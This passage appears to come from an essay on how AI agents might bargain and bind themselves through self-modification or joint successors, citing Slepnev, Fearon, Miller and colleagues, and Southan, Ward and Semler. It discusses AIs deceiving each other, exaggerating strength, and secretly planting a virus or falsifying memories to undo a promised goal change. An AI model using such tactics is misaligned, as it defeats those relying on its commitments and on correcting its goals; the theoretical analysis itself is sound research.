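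Hidden information makes the bargaining difficult. Suppose one agent has a secret weapon and demands a larger share of the successor's goals because of it. Proving that the weapon exists might make it useless. Slepnev suggested that the other agent first commit to granting the larger share if an inspection confirms the claim. It could do this by building its own successor with the commitment included while the first agent watches. His critics replied that mentioning a secret already reveals something, and that the second agent might reveal its own secrets by showing its successor's code. The secret might even be a way to cheat on such commitments.

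Agents also have an incentive to exaggerate their strength. Slepnev had suggested that instead of destroying a paperclip maximiser in a war, its opponent should merge with it and spend half the resources the war would have consumed on paperclips. A critic objected that the paperclip maximiser would then try to make itself harder to fight, which could start an arms race. Slepnev answered that the agents would account for the losses from a possible arms race when they bargained, so neither would need to start one. If they disagreed about who would win a war, they could simulate it, or fight over 1% of the universe, and accept the result as binding.

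He conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard, that almost nothing is known about it, and that it would probably involve many kinds of deception. He still expected the agents to reach an agreement because both would lose by fighting. But as the races to commit described earlier show, a shared interest in agreement doesn't guarantee it. The political scientist James Fearon traced wars between rational states mainly to private information and the inability to make binding commitments. A joint successor directly addresses the commitment problem, but the agents have to overcome the problem of private information before they can build it.

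### What stops the next modification

An agent that has modified itself to keep a promise can modify itself again, unlike a program submitted to a program game, which runs as written. Its new goals give some protection against this, because the usual reason for preserving goals now benefits its partners. The AI in the paperclip story now cares about people, so it doesn't want to become an AI that doesn't care about them.

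Even so, the motive for the first change may lead to another. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its goals to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree because, by their current goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after two voluntary changes that were each an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

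The agent could have prevented this by adding a rule to its goals when it first changed them, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goals. But its ally, the thumbtack maximiser, may not welcome this rule, because it protects only paperclips and does nothing to ensure that the agent will keep valuing thumbtacks. The allies could instead require every later change to be acceptable by both sets of original goals, but then they would be unable to give in to the third agent and might have to fight it.

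An agent can also arrange for its commitment to fail. Before changing its goals, it might hide a virus near its code that will later restore the old ones. The new version would not want this, so the paperclip AI spends considerable resources searching itself for such a virus. It can't trust its memory of never planting one, because its earlier self might have falsified that memory. It considers destroying itself, but decides that the danger is too small to justify it. Its partners also worry about a hidden virus, so they value its change of goals less.

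A promise can also be lost less directly, through reinterpretation. If a successor's goal is to do what its maker really wanted, it may conclude that the maker accepted the promise only under pressure, and remove the promise. To prevent this, the successor would have to treat the agreement itself as one of the sources of its goals.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, raise a more basic doubt about relying on an agent's goals to make it keep its promises. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't being irrational, because it no longer has the goal and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but on their view rationality doesn't require the agent to keep it. If they are right, a partner can't infer that a commitment will last just from knowing that the agent is rational and now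 has the right goals. The partner also needs to know how the agent decides whether to change its goals.

A joint successor is better protected against a hidden virus, because both agents watch it being built. But if it weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, it has the same reason as the two allies to accept the third agent's demand, and the original agents will no longer be running, so they can't object.
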